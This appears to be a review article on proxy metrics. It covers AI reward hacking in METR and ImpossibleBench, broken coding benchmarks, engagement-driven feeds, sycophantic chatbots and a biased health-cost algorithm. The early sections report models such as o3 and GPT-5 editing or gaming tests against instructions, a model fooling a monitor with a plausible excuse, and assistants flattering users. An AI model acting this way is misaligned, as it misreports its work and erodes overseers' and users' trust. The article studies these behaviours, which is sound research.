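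o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on the first set of tasks, HCAST, and in roughly 30% on the second, RE-Bench, including every run of one task. The model could read the entire scoring program on RE-Bench, which may explain much of the difference, but those tasks may also have been harder. Both rates could be too low, because each of the two detection methods missed cases that the other caught.

Confusion about the task does not explain all of this. After o3 produced one hacking plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On one task, METR also added instructions such as not to cheat, with 20 runs for each wording, but they had almost no effect.

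A high score doesn't by itself prove that a model has hacked, so someone usually has to inspect the work. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided the need for inspection in *ImpossibleBench* by building tasks that no model could pass honestly. They changed the tests in existing programming problems to contradict the written instructions. In one problem the correct count was 2, but the altered test required 3. The researchers told the models to put the instructions first, so any pass meant that a model had violated them.

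GPT-5, the strongest model in the experiment, passed 76% of the tasks taken from real software projects when the researchers changed one expected answer in the tests, and 54% when they instead added a test that contradicted an existing one. It passed only 2.9% of shorter, self-contained problems with one changed answer. These rates were measured under conditions that encouraged cheating. The models could not pass legitimately, could edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times with feedback after each failure.

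### What reduced it

On the shorter problems, Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts, all of which told the models not to modify the tests. With the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 still passed more than 85% of the problems with contradictory tests. The strictest prompt also told them to stop and explain if a test looked wrong, and the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On the larger software tasks, giving the models a way to quit and ask for a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

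A ban may therefore have little effect unless the model also has an acceptable way to fail. This would be consistent with the failure of METR's instructions, which told o3 how to behave but didn't give it such an option. The comparison is loose, though, because o3 could have attempted that task honestly.

Restricting access to the tests also helped. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, hacking fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Read-only access restored performance on those versions and prevented the models from editing the tests. However, a model could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

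Separate models used as monitors caught 86–89% of hacks on the shorter problems but only 42–65% on the larger ones. In one case, a monitor accepted a plausible explanation that a change was meant to keep old software working, although the change contradicted the task.

Other researchers have tried to change what a model learns in training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two small models on a number puzzle and let them overwrite the program that checked their answers. The training prompt told the models about this loophole, and they exploited it nearly every time. When the researchers removed that sentence for the test, the hacking almost disappeared. The models seem to have learned to hack when the prompt mentioned the loophole, rather than as a general habit. This is encouraging, but a developer can mention only loopholes it already knows about.

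A developer can also search for loopholes and close them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes reward hacking in the developer's own training runs. In some bug-repair tasks, setting up the project had left behind files that revealed the solution. The developers had an agent attack their training tasks, and it found many weaknesses that they had not seen in training or covered in their clean-up. They made repairs until the agent could find no more. This shows that reward hacking happens in commercial training as well as in laboratory tests. The agent's skill limited the search, so a later model may find weaknesses it missed.

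METR prefers fixes of this kind to penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating. The penalty makes obvious hacks less rewarding but doesn't affect hacks the monitor misses, so training may only make the behaviour harder to detect.

Even for a single model, hacking rates vary widely between tests. Claude Opus 4.5 never hacked in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), where the highest rate for any model was 13.9%, but it hacked 84% of the time on the Kernel-Bench tasks in *SpecBench* (2026). GPT-5.1-Codex hacked less often on those tasks, at 70.5%, but had a larger average gap between its score and its real performance, so the order of the two models depends on which measure is used. *SpecBench* also found that the gap widens as agents get more steps to work with, much as over-optimisation grows with distance in the experiment by Gao and colleagues.

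### When the scoring rule decides the result

Hacking also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same standard software. Cheating meant exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods. The estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

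| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure may make the first figure too low, because the model might have been able to complete some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

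The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, so a reader who sees only one needs to know which rule produced it. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement, but it still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR said that their review did not change its conclusions, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

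### Benchmarks as success metrics

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Developers use benchmarks to compare models, advertise new ones and decide what to work on next. OpenAI also used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. Each problem comes from a bug report in a public software project. The model is given the report and the code but not the tests, and it solves the problem if its fix passes every test.

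OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and remove the bad ones. It abandoned the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company re-examined 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need, such as a particular function name that the bug report never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

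The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. Selecting these problems also made the audit good at finding tests that were too strict but poor at finding tests that were too lenient, since a model would tend to pass those.

Some models had also seen the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and all three could reproduce solutions or exact details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it referred to a later version of the software, where the developers had added the option that the tests required. A model that remembers a task can pass faulty tests that lower the scores of models that only understand the problem. When the best scores are close together, as they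 were at around 80%, a small lead may reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a final human judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. This time the reviewers also looked for tests that accept incomplete work, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

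The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score means about 587 passes, but by the lower count only 531 tasks were sound. Even if the model solved every sound task, at least 56 passes must have come from broken ones. Lenient tests could account for some of these, and copying for others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

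OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in how people read them. But it is not the only source to report flaws in them. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post, reports one person's check of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This is weaker evidence than a review by several engineers, but it supports the same conclusion.

OpenAI attributes the problem to where the material came from. Programmers wrote the bug reports and tests to collaborate with one another, often over a long discussion, and a test only had to confirm one particular change. Like the billing codes in the stroke study, these records served their original purpose well enough but were a poor basis for deciding whether any other fix was correct.

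Benchmarks often lack evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Most papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The SWE-bench audits suggest that realistic tasks also need sound scoring.

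The percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Bean and colleagues also show how people can use a valid test to support an unsound claim. They judge GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid for school mathematics, but its creators also presented it as a way to probe reasoning, which needs more justification. This illustrates Messick's point that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score.

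### From test environments to ordinary use

These rates don't measure how often a model hacks when an ordinary programmer asks for help, because researchers choose tasks that make the behaviour visible. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), for instance, let a model rewrite the program that graded it, and stresses that production systems don't usually work this way. Restricting the model's access would be simpler than the remedy it studies. Zhong and colleagues cite a developer who complained that a coding assistant had deleted a test file instead of fixing the fault. The complaint suggests that such things happen outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show how often.

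The amount of harm is also uncertain. METR considered the hacks it saw in 2025 fairly benign, because the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways and the model described what it was doing. But reviewers find obvious hacks most easily, and the monitors in *ImpossibleBench* missed many hacks in complex software tasks.

Many everyday requests come with no tests, so the only score is whether the user likes the answer. METR expects a similar problem with these requests, with models learning to convince the judge instead of doing what the user wanted. OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering after an update in 2025, which suggests that the concern is realistic. The gold-model experiments could not have detected this kind of failure because they did not involve people whom a model could flatter.

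## Field experiments on platforms and chat assistants

Social media companies routinely run experiments with people, which the reward-model studies lacked. In these experiments, called A/B tests, the company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product, so a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the versions. However, the test covers only what the company chose to measure. Researchers have recently run similar experiments on chat assistants.

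### How a feed ranks posts

A feed has room for only a few of the posts that a user could see, so the platform's software scores the candidates and shows those with the highest scores. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, give the formula that Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses:

$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,p_i(x).$$

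Here $p_i(x)$ is the predicted chance that the user will take action $i$ on post $x$, such as clicking on it or saving it, and $w_i$ is the weight of that action. Actions the company wants to discourage get negative weights. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

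The weights can change which post ranks first. Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 10. A friend's holiday photo, with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, scores 0.30. An angry political post with a 5% chance of each scores 0.55 and ranks first. If the company cuts the weight of a reply to 2, the photo wins by 0.22 to 0.15, although the user and the predictions have not changed. Facebook made this type of decision when it changed its ranking goal in 2018. The formula also gives a reply the same credit whether it is meant to congratulate or insult the author.

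Pinterest uses an automatic search to find weights that improve measures linked to retention (whether users keep coming back) while holding immediate engagement steady. This makes immediate engagement a guardrail metric, which must not worsen as the main metric rises. Pinterest tests a new version of its home feed on about 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks before deciding whether to launch it.

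### Surrogates

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies use experiments to make decisions, based on a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and some run over 100,000. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, but companies care most about results over a quarter or a year, so they have to forecast them from short-term data. For example, a team may have seven days of data on clicks, likes and comments, and want to know how a new ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users six months later.

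The team needs a surrogate, a short-term outcome that can stand in for the long-term one. A surrogate is reliable if the change affects the long-term outcome only through the surrogate. Let $\Delta C$ be the change in clicks per user, $b$ the effect of one click on retention, and $d$ any effect of the change on retention that bypasses clicks. Then the change in retention is

$$\Delta R = b\,\Delta C + d,$$

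and a forecast from clicks is right only if $d$ is zero.

In a hypothetical news app's past data, one extra click per user is associated with 2 percentage points more retention. A redesign splits each article over two pages, which adds one click, so the company forecasts a gain of 2 points. But readers dislike the split, which directly lowers retention by 3 points, so the net effect is $2 \times 1 - 3 = -1$ point. The company's test measured clicks correctly but led it to launch a change that drives users away. A larger test would only have measured the extra click more precisely. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, an error in which the surrogate (here, clicks) predicts the wrong direction for the long-term effect.

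The example assumes that clicks cause retention, and past data can't establish that either, because people with more free time both click more and stay longer. If only half of the 2 points came from clicking, the redesign would lower retention by 2 points instead of 1. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which methods that relied on observed behaviour often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong.

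A company can instead learn from past experiments, but it needs at least as many long experiments as its forecast has short-term measures, and few companies have enough. Chance also sometimes puts more of the keenest users in one group, which raises both its early and its later figures. Across many experiments, this can make early and later figures look strongly linked even if none of the changes had any effect.

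A sound link between a short-term metric and a long-term outcome can also break once a team starts to exploit it, which is the causal form of Goodhart's law. One workshop participant described a company whose past experiments link users' activity on day 7 to their activity on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without giving anyone a better reason to stay.

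### How often short tests mislead

The workshop participants nevertheless thought that effects rarely change direction. Netflix researchers examined 200 A/B tests and found that the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of them. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Changes in the size of an effect are more common. One test at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later.

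Reversals are more common when a company changes the quality of what it shows. Sigerson and colleagues collect several examples.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent users only the more relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| Facebook removed some quality checks from its ranking, including one against clickbait | After a month, users saw about 0.4% more posts | After two years, users were less active |
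| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group |
| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |

Facebook's clickbait check was a case where the short-term metric and users' interests were most likely to conflict. A manager who looked only at the first month would have concluded that the check was bad for business.

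It is hard to say how rare such cases are. The Netflix comparison stops at two months, and Facebook's reversals took up to a year or two to appear. Even a 95% match would mean that a company running 10,000 tests a year made 500 decisions that two months of data would have changed. Companies also tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large, so their long experiments are unrepresentative. Most of the evidence comes from people who work for the platforms. They say that the published literature probably overstates how common reversals are, because reversals are interesting, but also that systematic public evidence is scarce. Their main advice is to run at least a few long experiments, since nothing else can show whether a surrogate works.

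### Is retention the goal?

In most of these comparisons, success means that people keep using the product. Wang and colleagues show how a company builds metrics around that assumption. They studied Pinterest users who had been active on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks, and asked which behaviour preceded at least three active days in each of the next two. About 4% of the users made this change. Clicking on more images and skimming many topics both predicted it until the researchers adjusted for how many images each user had seen. After the adjustment, both predicted a lower chance of the change, while saving images and exploring related ones in depth still predicted a higher one.

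These were only correlations, and they were modest. Given one user who became active and one who did not, the prediction model ranked them correctly 65–70% of the time. The A/B tests are better evidence. In one, Wang and colleagues rewarded recommendations that led users to download images or take screenshots later in the same session, and "successful sessions" rose by 0.36%. In the tests of deeper sessions, the number of weekly users also rose, by about 0.1%.

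Another test, at Pinterest, shows how an average can mislead. The company began to penalise images that people opened and left within one second without doing anything else. The overall figures for the home feed improved, but over a longer period engagement and retention worsened among less active users. The researchers found that a quick exit meant different things for more and less active users, so they cut the limit to half a second for the less active group. In a month-long test of the new version, the trends in active users were positive for both groups.

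The name "successful session" overstates what the metric measures. A session counts as successful if the user takes at least one action from a list that includes searching, so a session in which a person searches, finds nothing and gives up still counts. Wang and colleagues defend the metric by citing its correlation with retention.

That defence depends on how good a measure retention is. People return to a service because it helps them, because their friends use it, or because they have a habit they would like to break. Retention may be close to the goal if a company wants revenue, but if the company wants to benefit its users, retention is another proxy, and Wang and colleagues did not test it against any measure of benefit to users. Clicks may predict longer sessions, and longer sessions may predict earlier returns, but predicting earlier returns more accurately does not show that people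 are glad to return.

### A sleep reminder that raised late-night use

An experiment on a large Chinese short-video platform shows how far a usage metric can diverge from a stated goal. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign that the platform ran for about a week in spring 2022. The platform recruited 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small bonus to the ranking scores of these videos for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The bonus ended for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed.

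Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, against 2.3% of the control group. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. The difference in total use lasted about six weeks after the campaign, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

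If the whole effect came from the users who saw a reminder because of the bonus, their late-night use rose by about 93% during the campaign. That is a very large effect for one video of under 30 seconds, and Luo and colleagues attribute it to the recommender system. They argue that the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it, and that it changed what it showed them after the reminders provided new data.

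Several results fit this explanation. Games, anime and sports took up a larger share of the treated users' feeds for weeks after the campaign. The gains were larger for categories that had tended to appear in the same feeds as celebrity content before the experiment. Live-stream viewing, which the experiment's ranking system did not control, hardly changed. But the researchers inferred the mechanism from the feeds and could not observe the system's estimates of what each user liked. Their theory also predicts the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates are consistent with this prediction, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

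The experiment convincingly shows that the campaign increased the behaviour it was supposed to reduce. The platform would have considered the campaign a success if it had looked at total use, its central business metric, and might have done the same if it had counted how many people saw a reminder. Nobody measured sleep or well-being, so the users may have lost sleep, found videos they enjoyed more, or both. The platform would have needed to measure something other than use to find out whether the campaign had served its purpose.

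### What people do and what they say they want

People sometimes linger on a post without wanting more like it, so ranking by engagement can misjudge what they want. One alternative is to ask them. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed preferences" and those that people report "stated preferences".

Milli and colleagues compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets the engagement algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Each user then rated both sets, mixed in random order. The researchers did not assign anyone to use either feed, so the audit compares the tweets each method selects and people's immediate reactions to them. It can't show the effects of using either feed for months.

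The engagement algorithm selected tweets that were angrier than those in the comparison feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). They also expressed more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about that side. The comparison feed came from accounts the users had chosen to follow, so those choices alone cannot explain the difference.

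When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement algorithm. The evidence of a conflict between what people do and what they say they want is therefore strongest for political tweets.

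Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user had said they most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. A platform that ranked by stated preferences might therefore show people a calmer feed that agreed with them more. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of less hostile ones, they greatly reduced the hostility without adding to the bias towards the reader's own side. But they had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them.

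Other researchers have tried replacing the ranking. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted their feeds to promote, and the resulting order did not correlate with that of their engagement feeds. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own in a field experiment with 9,386 users, and reports less polarisation without a loss of engagement. A press release from Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment with a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. Users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much. These results suggest that platforms may be able to change their rankings with little loss of engagement or enjoyment, though users who agree to take part in such experiments may differ from those who don't.

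### The case for engagement metrics

Companies have good reasons to keep using engagement data. They get these data immediately and at almost no cost, whereas few users fill in surveys or press a button to say they don't want to see something again. The data are also partly informative, since the Twitter users rated the engagement feed slightly higher overall. Sigerson and colleagues add that it is often hard to find a better predictor of a long-term metric than its short-term version, such as one week of daily use to predict six months of it. Complex combinations of measures can be hard to explain, and managers lose trust in a number when nobody can tell them why it changed.

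This is a strong case for using engagement as one source of evidence, but a weaker case for defining success by it, because companies validate early engagement mainly against later engagement or revenue. If early engagement and these later measures rise together while users become worse off, the validation will still look good.

Surveys are also imperfect measures. Participants in the Twitter audit were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and some may have tired of answering the same questions about 20 tweets. Their answers also favoured their own political side, so asking them to reflect did not remove that bias. A rating, like a click, records a reaction at one moment, when people may not yet know whether what they are rating has helped them.

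### Chat assistants that agree with their users

This weakness matters especially for chat assistants, because developers use people's ratings both to train them and to compare them. The concern is sycophancy, the excessive agreement and flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common sycophancy is by giving 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

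The researchers then ran two randomised experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a hypothetical conflict and then read an AI response that either supported the person in the story or agreed with the Reddit vote. In the second, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with an assistant that was either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic assistant endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do.

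| Effect of the sycophantic assistant (ratings from 1 to 7) | Hypothetical conflict | Participants' own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they (or the person in the story) were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |

Participants in both experiments also trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more willing to use it again, so a company that had only the ratings would have judged it the better product.

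In the second experiment, nobody outside the conversation knew who had been at fault, but random assignment made the two groups comparable, so the difference in their judgements must have come from the assistants. Because the experiment compared the flattering assistant only with the critical one, it is hard to tell how far the first raised people's confidence and how far the second lowered it. Participants reported what they intended to do, but the researchers did not check whether anyone later apologised. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version with the same title in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and again found that a single conversation made people less willing to take responsibility.

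Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar preference in more ordinary tasks, but less sign of harm. They used instructions to create versions of one model that ranged from "objective", which put accuracy before agreement, to strongly sycophantic, and kept a baseline version without such instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the correct one 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

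The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 to get feedback on emails they had written. In the policy discussions, users rated their satisfaction with the objective version 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the baseline. They also found it less respectful and trusted it less. But the versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the final emails.

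The small samples don't fully explain these results. For the emails, the confidence intervals make it unlikely that any version's average differed from the baseline's by more than about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. A short complaint about the wrong headphones may be too easy to write for flattery to do much damage. The opinion result is little evidence about accuracy, because the policy questions had no correct answers. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help made it harder for novices to correct their misconceptions in a technical task. Together, the studies suggest that the harm from sycophancy depends on how much a person needs to hear that they are wrong.

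The reason for the low ratings is also unclear. The instructions changed the assistant's warmth along with its willingness to disagree, so users may have disliked its tone more than its honesty. If so, developers could make an accurate assistant more popular by giving it a warmer tone. More flattery did not always win more approval, since neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the baseline. The strongly sycophantic version did not score significantly worse either, even though it almost always gave up the correct answer under pressure, so a developer who relied on satisfaction ratings would have had little sign of the problem.

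Both research teams studied single sessions, so they could not measure retention. But if people act on the intentions they reported to Cheng and colleagues, the sycophantic assistant would also win a longer A/B test with retention as its success metric.

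## Comparing deployed systems with the outcomes they were meant to serve

The platforms in these experiments mostly validated one measure of use against another. To find out whether a system already in use serves its goal, researchers can collect the scores it gave to real people, find a record of something closer to the goal than the target variable, and compare the two. If a hospital uses a score to measure need, for example, patients with the same score should on average be equally ill, whichever group they belong to. For illness $H$, score $R$ and two groups $A$ and $B$, this means

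$$E[H \mid R=r, A] = E[H \mid R=r, B].$$

If one group is sicker at the same score, the score understates that group's need.

### Health costs and health needs

The best-known comparison of this kind, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined a real version of the hypothetical hospital's programme. American health systems used a commercial model to choose patients for extra care from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, such models scored about 200 million people a year. The study used the scores, bills and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The model used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked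 doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so an auditor who compared only predicted and actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

According to their medical records, Black patients at the 97th percentile of scores had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients at the same percentile. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same scores.

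The model could predict cost accurately and still be wrong about need, because care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than care for equally ill white patients. More accurate cost predictions would not have helped, because the costs themselves differed. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Black patients had lower bills for surgery and specialists but higher ones for emergency visits and dialysis.

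The researchers simulated a correction to estimate the effect on enrolment. They compared a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it, and gave the place to the Black patient if that patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. Black patients' share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This widely quoted figure measures the size of the gap but doesn't predict what a better model would achieve, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which a model would have to predict.

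The researchers also trained three new models in the same way, each on a different target variable. The table shows who and what fell in the top 3% of each model's scores.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
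| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also captured about 40% more of the illness in the whole population. The cost label had therefore been missing sick patients in general, and the comparison between races revealed this wider problem.

Obermeyer and colleagues consider it reasonable that the manufacturer chose to predict cost, since part of the programme's purpose was to save money. But such programmes mainly prevent emergencies and can increase spending on primary care, so even a hospital that cared only about its budget would have had a reason to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs.

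Doctors made many of the final decisions, but they corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have produced 29.2%.

After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed only the model's target, to one that combined health with cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They tested this on existing data, and the paper describes a corrected product only as a goal for later development. NIHCM, the foundation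 that funded the study, reports that the researchers also offered other organisations free help removing bias from their health algorithms.

### Five ways a label can mislead

Cost was a poor label because it measured the wrong thing, but a label can also mislead because an organisation's past decisions shaped its records. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sets out a causal framework that separates these problems. It distinguishes the outcome people care about, $Y^*$, from the recorded label, $Y$, and traces how past decisions affected both.

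| Source of bias | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | The label differs systematically from the outcome that matters | Bills understate the illness of people who get less care |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcome | Tutoring prevented some pupils from failing |
| Selective labels | The outcome appears in the records only after one kind of decision | A court can observe new arrests only among defendants it released |
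| Selection bias | Past decisions depended on people's characteristics, so some groups are over- or under-represented | Judges released some groups more often than others |
| Confounding | Something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome | A social worker heard worrying details in a phone call |

Measurement error can affect any label. The other four arise when the decision can change the outcome, as it usually does when an organisation allocates help or punishment. They don't arise when a model estimates the calories in a photographed meal, for example, because estimating the calories doesn't change them.

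A successful programme can look unnecessary when the data include its effects. Suppose 60 of 100 struggling pupils would fail without tutoring, but their school tutors all of them and only 20 fail. A model trained on the school's records would predict a 20% risk of failure for similar pupils. If the school then tutors only pupils with a high predicted risk, it will withdraw help from those who need it. The labels are accurate, but the school needed to know how many pupils would have failed without tutoring, which its records don't contain.

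Guerdan and colleagues divide model building into a measurement step, in which designers decide how the label relates to the outcome they want, and a prediction step, in which they train a model to predict the label. Testing on held-out records checks only the prediction step. Designers often take the measurement step without noticing, because using a label without adjustment amounts to assuming that it equals the outcome ($Y = Y^*$).

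Designers can examine that assumption with the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from Chouldechova and colleagues. They imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what would still worry them. A perfect prediction of medical costs would still have ranked Black patients below equally ill White patients, so the test would have exposed the hospital's problem before anyone trained a model. The test costs nothing, but it finds only the problems that the designers can think of.

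Another method is to check a model against outcomes it was not trained to predict. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where this check supported the use of a proxy. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps child welfare staff decide which reports of abuse to investigate by predicting the chance that a child will be removed from home. Removal is partly the agency's decision, so it may reflect the agency's habits as well as danger to the child. But other researchers found that the scores identified children with a higher risk of going to hospital with an injury.

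Hospital records of children's injuries are useful evidence because hospital staff, rather than the agency, create them. They are still incomplete, since they omit injured children whose families did not seek treatment.

### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong thing

Checking a model against other outcomes doesn't settle how much better it should predict the right outcome than the wrong one. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns this comparison into a statistical test. Its main example is a law school that wants a model to identify applicants who will do well, not simply applicants of one race or gender. The school cannot observe success directly, but it has grades and bar exam results. Coston calls these "permissible proxies" and calls race and gender "impermissible proxies".

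1. The auditor chooses at least one permissible and one impermissible outcome, each with two possible values, and collects them for people whom the model has scored.
2. Using part of the data, the auditor converts the model's score into a separate probability for each outcome. This step, called calibration, makes the most of whatever the score reveals about each outcome.
3. On the remaining data, the auditor calculates the loss for each person and outcome, a number that is larger when the probability was further from what happened.
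4. With one permissible outcome, the auditor calculates the difference $\Delta_i = L_i^{\text{impermissible}} - L_i^{\text{permissible}}$ for each person and tests whether the differences tend to be above zero. With several, the auditor ranks each person's losses and tests whether the impermissible outcome ranks worse than it would by chance.
5. If the model predicts the impermissible outcome clearly worse, it passes. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

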